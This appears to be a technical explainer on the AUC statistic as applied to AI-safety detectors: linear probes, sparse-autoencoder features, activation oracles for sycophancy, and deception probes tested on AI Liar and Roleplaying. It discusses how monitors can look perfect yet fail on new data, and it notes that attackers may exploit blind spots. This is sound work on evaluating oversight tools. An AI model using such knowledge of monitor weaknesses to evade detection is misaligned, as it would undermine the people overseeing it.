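The AUC formula compares each positive with every negative, even when the researcher wrote the prompts as matched pairs. Suppose three matched pairs have scores of 2 and 1, 4 and 3, and 6 and 5, with the positive first. Every positive scores higher than its own partner, but positives score higher in only six of the nine possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.67. The AUC is the relevant figure for a monitor with one fixed threshold, because real prompts arrive without their partners. The comparison within pairs shows that, in this example, the score always rises when the property appears, which might interest a researcher more than an operator.

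### Ties

When several items have the same score, no threshold can separate them, so the sweep passes them all in one step. If the tied group includes both positives and negatives, the curve moves diagonally. The diagonal cuts the corresponding block of cells in half, which is why each tied pair counts as ½.

Hanley and McNeil's own example has many ties. A reader rated CT images from 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a scale from 1 to 5:

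| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Abnormal | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 |

The abnormal image has the higher rating in 2,487 of the 2,958 pairs, the ratings are equal in 310, and the normal image has the higher rating in 161. Counting each tie as half a success gives 2,642 out of 2,958, or 0.893, which equals the area under the straight-line curve. Counting every tie as a success would have given 0.946, and as a failure 0.841. Hanley and McNeil think 0.893 slightly underestimates the reader's ability, because a finer scale would have broken some of the ties. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911.

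Sparse autoencoder features have far more ties than most scores, because they are exactly zero on most inputs. Suppose a feature is active on 60% of the positives and on none of the negatives. The curve goes straight up to (0, 0.6). The remaining items are all tied at zero, so the curve then runs diagonally to (1, 1). The area is 0.6 plus half of 0.4, or 0.80. Although this feature produces no false positives when it is active, its AUC is lower than that of the ten-prompt detector, which produces both false positives and false negatives.

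A program that processes tied items one at a time, in the order of the data file, can give the wrong AUC. If the file lists the positives first, the curve reaches the top before it moves right, and the AUC comes out as 1.00 instead of 0.80. If the file lists the negatives first, it comes out as 0.60. Standard statistical software groups tied scores, but a researcher who gets a perfect result for a sparse feature from their own script should first check how it handles ties.

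If the score is only ever yes or no, the curve has a single point between its two ends. The area under the two straight lines is

AUC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

For the feature above this gives (1 + 0.6 − 0) / 2 = 0.80, if the researcher records only whether the feature is active. The strength of a feature adds surprisingly little when it is rarely active on negatives. Let A be the AUC among only those pairs where the feature is active on both prompts. The full AUC is then

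(1 + TPR − FPR) / 2 + TPR × FPR × (A − ½)

where TPR and FPR are the shares of positives and negatives on which the feature is active at all. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1, the first part is 0.75, and even perfect ranking among the active cases raises the total only to 0.78.

The yes/no formula also helps to spot a common mistake, computing the AUC from a detector's decisions instead of its scores. The hundred invented prompts from earlier had a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 12% at a threshold of 0.5. The decisions alone give an AUC of 0.86, the same as the accuracy. The four score bands give 0.92, although they too lump many different scores together. Reporting 0.86 as the AUC gives only the accuracy at one threshold, averaged over the two groups, and understates how well the scores rank the prompts.

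### Changing the scale

The pair count uses only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves their order leaves the AUC the same. Multiplying the ten scores in the example by 100, taking their logarithms, or replacing 9.1 with 9,000 leaves the AUC at 0.88. For a linear probe, the constant b and the sigmoid don't affect the AUC.

AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the texts, so researchers can compare a probe with a single feature, and they don't need to standardise features before testing them one by one. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) compared single features from sparse autoencoders trained on differently scaled versions of the same activations. Their baseline used individual coordinates of the activations, with no training. Multiplying a coordinate by a positive number, or subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation,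 doesn't change how it ranks the texts, so the three versions of the baseline had identical AUCs.

The change of scale has to be the same for every prompt and come after the pooling. Applying the sigmoid to each token and then averaging can reverse a ranking. Suppose one prompt has weighted sums of 8, −2 and −2 on its three tokens, and another has 1, 1 and 1. The first has the higher mean, 1.33 against 1.00, but after a sigmoid on each token it has the lower mean, 0.41 against 0.73. Rounding can also create ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of anything above about 17 is exactly 1, so the highest-scoring prompts can end up with the same score. Computing the AUC from the weighted sums avoids this.

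The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it carries no information about the distances between them. A positive scoring 5.01 against a negative scoring 5.00 counts as much as a positive scoring 9 against a negative scoring 1, although a slight rewording of the input could reverse the first result. A high AUC also doesn't show that an example with a score of 0.9 has a 90% probability of being positive. Most importantly for an operator, the AUC doesn't indicate where to set the threshold or whether the threshold that came with the detector is any good.

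### An accuracy of 0.50 with an AUC of 0.83

Activation oracles provide a clear case of a badly placed threshold. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles were difficult to use off the shelf and that their answers were often vague and sometimes made up. Bauer and colleagues re-examined one of the problems, near-chance performance on yes/no tasks such as detecting sycophancy (a model telling people what they want to hear).

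The oracle answers such a question by computing a logit, a score not yet converted into a probability, for each possible next word. Choosing whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher logit is the same as using the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit as the score and setting the threshold at zero. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question is, so their scores tend to fall below zero for both positives and negatives. On a task of detecting sycophancy from the activations on a model's written reasoning, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but its logit differences had an AUC of 0.83.

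The ten toy scores show how both figures can be right. Subtracting 10 from each score makes them run from −9.2 to −0.9. With a threshold of zero, the detector then flags nothing, so it gets every negative right and every positive wrong, and its accuracy is 0.50. The AUC is still 0.88 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. Moving the threshold to −5 raises the accuracy to 0.80.

The post *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that changing "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" can easily move an oracle's accuracy by 20 percentage points, because the wording shifts the balance between "Yes" and "No" answers. The AUC stays fairly stable, and the post recommends it as the default measure for yes/no questions to oracles.

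That stability depends on computing the AUC separately for each wording. Suppose that under one wording, two positives score 5 and 6 and two negatives score 1 and 2, and that another wording adds 10 to all four scores. Each wording has an AUC of 1.00, but the AUC for all eight scores together is 0.75, because the second wording's negatives outrank the first wording's positives. A team that runs a monitor with one threshold across several prompts or applications should know the combined AUC.

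The AUC of 0.83 corrects the earlier diagnosis by showing that the oracle's output contains information about sycophancy. A user with labelled examples could exploit it by moving the threshold, but without them accuracy would still be about 0.50. Even at the best threshold, accuracy would be only about 75% on a balanced test set if the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread. The AUC also doesn't show whether the oracle detects anything deeper than the text. Both studies warn that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby words from the activations and answer from those. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the results matched those of linear probes but never significantly exceeded them, so the much simpler probe seems the better choice for a fixed yes/no question.

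### Values below 0.5

Reversing the sign of a score changes its AUC from A to 1 − A. A score with an AUC of 0.02 therefore separates the two groups almost perfectly, and reversing its sign gives a detector with an AUC of 0.98. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes values close to 0 as poor classification, which is true of the detector before the sign is reversed but misleading about how well the score separates the groups.

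The simplest explanation for an AUC well below 0.5 is that the labels or the sign of the score are reversed. It can also happen by chance, because a useless score has an AUC below 0.5 about half the time, and in a small test the AUC can be far below. The detector may also have learned something that goes with the property in the training data but against it in the test data. This is probably what happened to the lie detector whose AUC dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. Reversing its sign would raise its AUC to 0.672 on the second test but lower it to 0.099 on the first.

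Choosing the sign after seeing the test results inflates the AUC. If a feature's values are random numbers, its AUC on five positives and five negatives will average 0.5, but reversing the sign whenever the result is below 0.5 raises the average to 0.66. Xiao and Wilson avoided this by choosing both the feature and its sign on 600 texts and computing the AUC on 1,200 others. *PEAK* instead fixes the sign in its formula, which always treats prompts for nudity as the positives and higher activation as evidence of them, so a feature that activates less on those prompts gets a value below 0.5.

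A score can carry information even when its AUC is exactly 0.5. Suppose two positives score 1 and 10 and two negatives score 5 and 6. The positive has the higher score in two of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.5, but a rule that flagged scores far from the middle would make no mistakes. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it only measures rules of the form "flag everything above the threshold". A histogram of the two groups' scores would show the pattern.

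### The AUC of a single feature

Researchers in 2026 often use the AUC to show that a single sparse autoencoder feature detects a concept. *PEAK* computes it for each feature linked to nudity at each step of image generation, after averaging the feature's activation over the positions in the image. The mean AUC of the selected features stays above 0.8 at every step. The test appears to use the same 100 matched pairs of prompts that the researchers used to select the features, which would make the AUCs somewhat too high.

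A mean of several AUCs is also not the AUC of any detector. Suppose one feature is active on half of the positives, a second feature is active on the other half, and neither is active on any negative. Each feature has an AUC of 0.75, so the mean is 0.75, but a detector that adds the two features has an AUC of 1.00. This could matter for *PEAK*, whose features respond to different parts of the body.

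A high AUC for a single feature doesn't show that the sparse autoencoder helped to find it. Xiao and Wilson tested this on three small language models and three sets of texts, labelled by emotion, news topic and film rating. Their baseline used raw coordinates, which were directions taken from the matrix that converts a model's final activations into scores for the next token. In all 18 settings, the best raw coordinate for each class had a higher AUC than the feature chosen by the same procedure, by 0.0002 to 0.1838. Xiao and Wilson point out that these are not 18 independent tests, because they combine nine pairs of model and task with two levels of sparsity. They also used only one kind of sparse autoencoder, on small models. Still, their baseline takes almost no compute, and without it a reader can't tell whether an AUC of 0.9 for a feature is impressive.

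Ties can also make a sparse feature's AUC fall sharply when the texts change. One feature in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on prompts translated into French. When the researchers checked the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was less active in all of them than in English, and it was inactive in French. If a feature is inactive on a positive prompt, that prompt at best ties with the negatives, and any threshold low enough to flag it also flags every other prompt in the set.

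## How certain the area is, and how chance can produce 1.00

An AUC measured on a hundred prompts estimates the AUC the detector would achieve on an unlimited supply of prompts from the same source. Another hundred prompts would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how large such differences usually are. In a large test, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. This rule becomes less accurate as the AUC approaches 1, and it fails at 1.00.

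### The standard error

The pairs behind an AUC overlap, so they are not independent. If one positive has an unusually low score, it may lose to dozens of negatives at once. Hanley and McNeil give a formula that allows for this. With θ for the true AUC, n_P for the number of positives and n_N for the number of negatives,

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n_P − 1)(Q1 − θ²) + (n_N − 1)(Q2 − θ²)] / (n_P × n_N)

Q1 is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both score higher than one randomly chosen negative. Q2 is the probability that one randomly chosen positive scores higher than two randomly chosen negatives. If two comparisons that share a prompt were independent, Q1 and Q2 would both equal θ² and only the first term would remain.

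In Hanley and McNeil's CT example, with 58 normal and 51 abnormal images and an AUC of 0.893, Q1 is 0.818 and Q2 is 0.831. The standard error is 0.032, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.96. Treating the 2,958 pairs as independent would have given a standard error of 0.006. Hanley and McNeil also calculate that if each image appeared in only one pair, a standard error of 0.03 would require about 100 pairs, or 200 images, so the 2,958 overlapping pairs give roughly the same precision as 100 separate ones.

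Q1 and Q2 are unknown before a study, but they can be approximated from θ alone:

Q1 = θ / (2 − θ) and Q2 = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.99 on 50 positives and 50 negatives. Then θ² is 0.9801, Q1 is 0.9802 and Q2 is 0.9850. The three terms in the square bracket add up to 0.256. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.010.

For an estimated AUC of 0.99, going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval from 0.970 to 1.010, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. The true AUC can be at most 0.01 above the estimate but much further below it, so a symmetric interval fits poorly. Hanley and McNeil advise against one when the expected number of misranked pairs, counted in equivalent independent pairs, is below five. Here the 50 + 50 prompts are equivalent to about 97 independent pairs, of which 1%, or about one, would be misranked.

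A common remedy is to compute the interval for the log-odds, ln(θ / (1 − θ)), and convert the two ends back. For the probe this gives 0.93 to 0.999. The same method gives about 0.90 to 0.996 for the *D-Scope* result, which was 0.980 on 35 positive and 83 negative images. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) reports simulations with 40 subjects and a true AUC of 0.9. Three common "95%" intervals contained the true value only 88–90% of the time, while the log-odds interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

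The approximations for Q1 and Q2 assume that the scores in each group follow an exponential distribution. Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, object that real scores often don't. For the probe above, the formula implies that increasing the negatives from 50 to 5,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.0101 to 0.0099, while increasing the positives from 50 to 5,000 would lower it to 0.0017. This asymmetry comes from the assumed distributions, and another detector might not have it.

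Cortes and Mohri also give the largest variance that any continuous distribution of scores allows, θ(1 − θ) divided by the size of the smaller group. This puts the probe's standard error at no more than 0.014, whichever group has 50 prompts. They consider such limits too loose for most practical purposes, but the formula shows why having many negatives can't make up for a shortage of positives. Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, warns that the sample size a study appears to need depends heavily on the variance its planners assume.

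### DeLong's method and the bootstrap

Once the scores are in, a researcher can estimate the standard error without assuming a distribution. The usual method comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. For each positive, it takes the share of negatives that score lower, and for each negative, the share of positives that score higher. Statisticians call these shares placements. In the ten-prompt example from earlier, the placements are

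| | Placements | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.032 |
| Negatives | 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.032 |

Both means equal the AUC. The squared standard error is the positives' variance divided by the number of positives, plus the negatives' variance divided by the number of negatives. Here that is 0.0064 + 0.0064 = 0.0128, so the standard error is 0.11. The AUC of 0.88 could easily have come from a detector with a true AUC of 0.70. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) points out that the simple structure of this calculation shows what determines the uncertainty. In this example, all of it comes from the two lowest positives and the two highest negatives.

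The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated random sampling. A program draws 50 positives at random from the 50 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the negatives, computes the AUC, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, describe a widely used program that does 2,000 repeats by default. In their experience, this is enough to estimate only the first significant digit reliably, and the second takes about 10,000 repeats. The bootstrap is slower than DeLong's method, but it also works for quantities that DeLong's method can't handle, such as a partial area.

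Both methods treat the detector as fixed. If a researcher trains a probe once and then bootstraps the test prompts, the interval leaves out variation in the AUC from using different training prompts or a different layer. To include it, the researcher has to repeat the training and the choice of layer in every draw, then score the prompts that the draw left out.

### Comparing two detectors on the same prompts

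Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.96 and a single feature has 0.93 on the same prompts, each with a standard error of 0.025. Their separate intervals overlap heavily, and a reader might conclude that the test can't tell them apart. But some prompts are hard for both detectors, so an unlucky sample lowers both AUCs together, and most of that bad luck cancels in the difference. The standard error of the difference is

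√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two estimates. If the detectors had been tested on separate prompts, r would be zero and the standard error of the difference would be 0.035, larger than the difference itself. If r is 0.9, it falls to 0.011 and the gap of 0.03 is very unlikely to be chance. DeLong's method estimates r from the placements. A bootstrap scores both detectors on each redrawn set of prompts and records the difference.

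In an extreme case, Robin and colleagues compared the original ROC curve of a clinical score with smoothed versions of it. One kind of smoothing lowered the AUC by 5.1 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.0006. Another lowered it by only 1.5 points, but the smoothed curve followed the original so closely that the p-value was 0.0000006.

Testing each detector on a separate set of prompts loses the advantage of pairing. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an unpaired test would need 176 positives and 176 negatives per detector to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUC of 0.825 from one of 0.900. A paired test usually needs far fewer, but it doesn't correct for repeated comparisons. Twenty equally good probes make 190 pairs, and about nine or ten of those pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level.

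### An interval of zero width

When the AUC is 1.00, the Hanley–McNeil, DeLong and bootstrap methods all return a standard error of zero. In the Hanley–McNeil formula, θ, Q1 and Q2 are all 1, so every term is zero. In DeLong's, every placement is 1, so the variance is 0. In the bootstrap, every positive that can be drawn outranks every negative, so each resample also has an AUC of 1.00. The log-odds interval can't be computed, because it requires dividing by zero. These methods estimate uncertainty from misranked pairs, and the sample contained none, so an interval from 1.00 to 1.00 doesn't mean that the true AUC is known.

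Software has sometimes reported wrong confidence intervals for an AUC of 1.00. Anderson (2009), in *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, asked the makers of the statistics package Stata why it printed an interval of 0.00023 to 0.05006 for such an AUC. They confirmed a bug and suggested counting each subject as one successful trial, which gave a lower limit of 0.925 for a dataset of 47 subjects. But a subject can only be ranked correctly against a subject from the other group, and only 15 of the 47 were positives.

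Counting every pair as a trial is worse. A test with 50 positive and 50 negative prompts would have 2,500 successes in 2,500 trials, which seems to put the true AUC above 0.998 with 95% confidence. But the pairs share prompts, so they aren't independent, and the test still has only 100 prompts' worth of evidence. One more positive that scored below all the negatives would add 50 misranked pairs. One of the intervals that Kottas and colleagues recommend for small samples can be computed when the AUC is 1.00, but the result means little. Its lower limit for 100 subjects is 0.995, which is just 1 minus its continuity correction of 1/(2n).

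A defensible bound uses each prompt once. Match the 50 positives at random with the 50 negatives, and the test contains 50 separate comparisons. The detector gets each one right with probability θ, so it gets all 50 right with probability θ⁵⁰. If θ were below 0.942, this would happen less than 5% of the time. A researcher who sees perfect separation can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true AUC is at least 0.942. In general,

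lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the size of the smaller group. Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, report this bound, 0.887 for 25 pairs, for a blood test for sepsis.

| Prompts in the smaller group | Lower bound when the AUC is 1.00 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.887 |
| 50 | 0.942 |
| 100 | 0.970 |
| 300 | 0.990 |

For Anderson's 15 positives, at the same 97.5% confidence level as Stata's workaround, the bound is 0.78 instead of 0.925.

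The bound is conservative because it uses only 50 of the 2,500 comparisons, and getting all 2,500 right is usually much harder. Obuchowski and Lieber found in 2002 that the difference in difficulty depends on the shape of the ROC curve. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with a true AUC of 0.942 would almost never separate 50 + 50 prompts perfectly. Under that assumption, the lower bound would be about 0.99.

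For other curves, the conservative figure cannot be improved. Suppose 94.2% of positives score above every negative, and the other 5.8%, perhaps attacks in a language missing from the training data, score below every negative. The true AUC is 0.942, but a test with 50 positives gives 1.00 whenever it includes none of these low-scoring positives. That happens 5% of the time, so 0.942 is exactly right for this detector. An operator who expects attackers to look for blind spots should probably prefer the conservative figure.

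### No false alarms at a fixed threshold

The same arithmetic applies to a detector with a threshold that was fixed before the test. If its true FPR is f, the chance of no false alarms on n negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest FPR that a clean result leaves plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 negatives, the bound is 5.8%. A monitor that raised no false alarms in such a test could still flag 58,000 of every million harmless requests. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table gives the number of negatives needed to support a claim with 95% confidence, and how much a single false alarm adds.

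| Claim about the true FPR | Negatives needed, no false alarms | Negatives needed, one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Misses work the same way. If the detector flags all 50 positives, its true TPR is at least 94.2%, with the same confidence.

These figures don't hold if the researcher chose the threshold after seeing the test scores. Putting the threshold just above the highest-scoring negative example always gives zero false alarms on that test set, and a threshold set by ranking the negatives needs a different calculation.

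### Perfect scores found by searching

The bounds above also assume that the researcher chose one detector before the test. Sparse autoencoders make it easy to try thousands of features as detectors. Suppose a feature is unrelated to the property, and its values are continuous, so there are no ties. In a test with five positive and five negative prompts, every set of five prompts is equally likely to have the five highest values. There are 252 such sets, and only one contains all five positives, so the feature has a 1 in 252 chance of an AUC of 1.00.

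That probability is small for one feature, but in a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, about 65 meaningless ones would separate the ten prompts perfectly by chance. A researcher who accepted either sign would find about 130. The last column of the table uses the size of the largest sparse autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Prompts | Chance for one feature | Expected among 16,384 | Expected among 34 million |
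|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 1 in 252 | 65 | 135,000 |
| 10 + 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 0.09 | 184 |
| 15 + 15 | 1 in 155 million | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

Real features are often zero, and the resulting ties make perfect separation by chance less likely. The chance of perfectly separating 5 + 5 prompts is about 1 in 154,000 for a feature that is active on a random tenth of prompts, and 1 in 404 for one that is active on half of them. Taking the maximum over a long prompt's tokens makes most features active on far more prompts, which brings their chance closer to the 1 in 252 expected without ties. Correlations between features don't change the expected number that separate the prompts perfectly by chance, but they do make such features tend to occur in groups.

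Larger tests make perfect scores rare, but the best of many features can still score well above 0.5 by chance. Among 16,384 independent, continuous features unrelated to the label, the best would typically have an AUC of about 0.84 with 20 prompts in each class and about 0.72 with 50 in each.

Training a linear probe also searches through all directions in activation space. If each activation vector has more dimensions than there are training prompts, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Activation vectors have thousands of dimensions and many studies use only hundreds of prompts, so an AUC of 1.00 on a probe's own training data is no evidence that the probe has found a real difference between the groups.

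### Separate data and shuffled labels

The simplest protection is to make every choice on the separate selection data described earlier. Each of the 65 features that reached 1.00 by chance has a 1 in 252 chance of separating 5 new positive and 5 new negative examples, so on average 0.26 of them would do so. If the researcher tests only one feature on the new data, its AUC needs no correction for the search, and the bounds above apply. If the researcher tests all 65 and reports the best, its AUC still needs a correction, though for a much smaller search.

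A permutation test checks the whole procedure, including the search:

1. Run the procedure on the real labels and record the AUC.
2. Shuffle the labels, run the entire procedure again, and record the new AUC.
3. Repeat the second step B times, and count the number of shuffles, r, that match or beat the real result.
4. Compute the p-value, (1 + r) / (1 + B).

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001.

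The program has to repeat the search after every shuffle. Suppose a researcher finds one of the 65 lucky features, keeps it fixed, and shuffles only the labels of the ten prompts. The feature reaches an AUC of 1.00 in about 1 shuffle in 252, so the p-value is about 0.004 and the feature looks like a discovery. If the program searches all 16,384 features again after each shuffle, it will nearly always find one with an AUC of 1.00, and the p-value will be close to 1. For this reason, Kolev and colleagues repeat their gene selection for every shuffle.

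In a permutation test on matched pairs, the program should swap labels only within each pair, so that every shuffled dataset still has one positive and one negative per topic. The ten medical pairs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. A small p-value is evidence that the result isn't due to chance, but the probe may still rely on a shortcut. The probes that had learned to recognise the layout of benchmark questions would pass this test easily, because layout was correlated with the labels.

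Some researchers want a list of features connected with a property, not one detector. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to limit the share of false discoveries in such a list. The method makes an artificial copy of each feature, built to have the same correlations with the other features but no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain. It then trains one classifier on the originals and copies, and compares the size of each feature's weight with that of its copy. A copy can get a larger weight than its original only by chance, so the number of copies that do so by a given margin provides an estimate of how many originals exceed their copies by that margin through chance.

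Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. The method kept 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. That guarantee requires a good model of the features' distribution. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which can't be quite right for values that are never negative and often zero. Enkhbayar also treats most of the 383 rejected features as noise, which the test doesn't justify, since the classifier may give a useful feature little weight when another has the same information. The only reported accuracy, 77.4%, comes from the training sentences, so the selected features still need to be tested on new sentences.

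### Related prompts

The calculations so far treat each prompt as independent evidence, but generated prompts often aren't independent. Suppose the 50 positives are ten paraphrases of each of five templates, and the 50 negatives are made the same way from five other templates. If paraphrases of the same template all get about the same score, the test effectively has only five positives and five negatives. An AUC of 1.00 then supports a lower bound of 0.55 instead of 0.94, and the chance that a meaningless feature separates the groups perfectly is close to 1 in 252.

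In most cases, prompts from the same template are neither fully independent nor fully redundant. A standard approximation from survey research is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between scores from the same template. With ten paraphrases per template and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 50 positives from five templates count as about 9.1 independent ones. Writing another ten paraphrases of each template would raise that only to about 9.5, while adding five new templates with ten paraphrases each would double it to about 18.

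The bootstrap can allow for this by drawing whole templates with replacement and including all the prompts, positive and negative, from each template it draws. For *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, where several worked solutions share one arithmetic problem, it would draw whole problems. For an agent, it would draw whole runs, or even whole tasks, because different moments in one run share most of their text. Even this kind of bootstrap is unreliable with only five templates, and it still gives an interval of zero width when the AUC is 1.00.

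A permutation test must also keep all the prompts from a template together. If each template supplies only positives or only negatives, the test shuffles labels between whole templates, and five positive and five negative templates allow only 252 arrangements. The 299 prompts in the table of negatives needed for a claim about the FPR must be unrelated to each other.

Matched pairs need a similar correction at an AUC of 1.00, because the positive and negative in a pair share a topic and their scores may be correlated. Comparisons are independent only if they have no topic in common. Comparing a positive with a negative from another pair involves two topics, so 50 matched pairs provide only 25 independent comparisons, and the lower bound is 0.887 instead of 0.942.

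## What an AUC of 1.00 says and leaves unsaid

An AUC of 1.00 means that every positive in the test scored higher than every negative, so any threshold between the highest negative score and the lowest positive score makes no mistakes on these prompts. The figure describes only this sample, and the lower bounds above indicate how low the AUC could plausibly be on new prompts from the same source. Like any AUC, it depends only on the order of the scores.

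### Rounding and training data

An AUC of 0.995 or higher appears as 1.00 when rounded to two decimals. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, an AUC of 0.996 means 4,000 of the million pairs are misranked. Four positives that score below every negative are enough to produce this figure, and an operator could catch all four only by flagging every input.

Reporting the AUC to three decimals is safer but can still hide a misranked pair. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested deception probes on about 61 positives and 61 negatives, which make about 3,700 pairs. One misranked pair would lower the AUC to 0.9997, which rounds to 1.000. A researcher can show whether the separation is perfect by reporting the lowest positive score and the highest negative score.

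Whether the AUC was measured on training data also matters. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activations just before it began to answer. There were 18 probes, one for each combination of three models, three question sets and two prompt styles. Each probe had tens of thousands of activation values per question but only 120 training questions. Eleven of the probes had an AUC of 1.00 on those training questions. On held-out questions, the AUCs of those 11 ranged from 0.48 to 0.86, and three were at 0.50 or below.

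### Narrow and wide gaps

Two invented detectors, each tested on five positives and five negatives, both have an AUC of 1.00:

| | Positives | Negatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 8.3, 7.2, 6.0, 5.4, 5.1 | 5.0, 4.4, 3.1, 2.5, 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Detector B | 9.6, 9.2, 8.9, 8.3, 8.0 | 2.0, 1.7, 1.3, 0.9, 0.4 | 6.0 |

Suppose rewording a prompt can move its score by up to 0.4 in either direction. In the worst case, three of detector A's 25 pairs change order and its AUC drops to 0.88, while detector B's ranking can't change. An operator could also set detector B's threshold anywhere between 2.0 and 8.0, but detector A's has to be between 5.0 and 5.1.

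The raw gap is a crude measure. Multiplying all of detector A's scores by 100 would widen its gap to 10 without improving the detector. The gap also depends on only two prompts, and adding prompts can shrink it but never widen it. Dividing the distance between the two groups' means by the standard deviation within the groups gives a steadier measure, about 2.2 for detector A and 11.7 for detector B. If the scores are normally distributed with these means and spreads, detector A's true AUC is only about 0.94, so its perfect result was partly luck, and detector B's is indistinguishable from 1. Five scores per group are too few to check whether the scores are normally distributed, and even a detector with a wide gap may miss a kind of positive that the test didn't include.

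An operator who chooses a threshold before the test may place it outside the gap. With a threshold of 8.5, detector B misses two of its five positives even though its AUC is 1.00. When the threshold comes from other data, a shift in the scores can leave it in the wrong place without changing the AUC, as with the activation oracles. *REDE* (2026) warns of this problem in gene-based cancer tests.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved a detector and its threshold between 20 subject areas. The mean AUC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within an area to 0.943 across areas. But a threshold that gave an FPR of 5% in one area gave a median FPR of 7% in others, and 26–31% or more in the worst twentieth of cases.

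### When several detectors reach 1.00

The AUC can't exceed 1, so a test can no longer rank detectors once they all reach it. Researchers call such a test saturated.

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes saturated their first test. In each pair of prompts, one system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that it was an honest assistant and the other that it was a deceptive one. The same true statement, without its last five words, followed both system prompts. The probes used only the activations on the statement. Some probe directions came from logistic regression and others from subtracting the mean activation on negatives from the mean on positives. Bajwa and Poesio then tested the probes on two other sets of deceptive and honest answers, AI Liar and Roleplaying.

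| Probe | Held-out statements | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Difference of means, mean over tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, mean over tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression, attention pooling | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

The three probes with perfect scores on the held-out statements scored only 0.65–0.71 on Roleplaying. The probe with the lowest held-out score did slightly better on Roleplaying than two of the perfect ones, although the confidence intervals overlap. The probe that scored 0.996 on the held-out statements, which rounds to 1.00 at two decimals, did worst on both new sets.

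In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt differs. In Roleplaying, the scenario stays the same and the answers differ, which may explain the drop. Bajwa and Poesio also suspect that their model was too small. They note that a similar probe from Apollo Research had an AUC of 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so a good score on that set is possible.

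Saturation also affects choices researchers make before the final test. In cross-validation on the training data, layers 12 and 13 both had an AUC of 1.000, and every layer from 11 to 20 had at least 0.996. Bajwa and Poesio used layer 12 because their rule was to take the earliest of the best layers.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a similar tie between strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. With 100 examples per class, every strength gave a cross-validated AUC of about 1. Choosing the first of the tied settings would have meant using the strongest penalty, which makes logistic regression almost identical to a difference of means. The choice could matter, because in a harder comparison with 2,000 examples, the difference of means had an AUC of 0.741 and the learned direction had an AUC of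 0.806.

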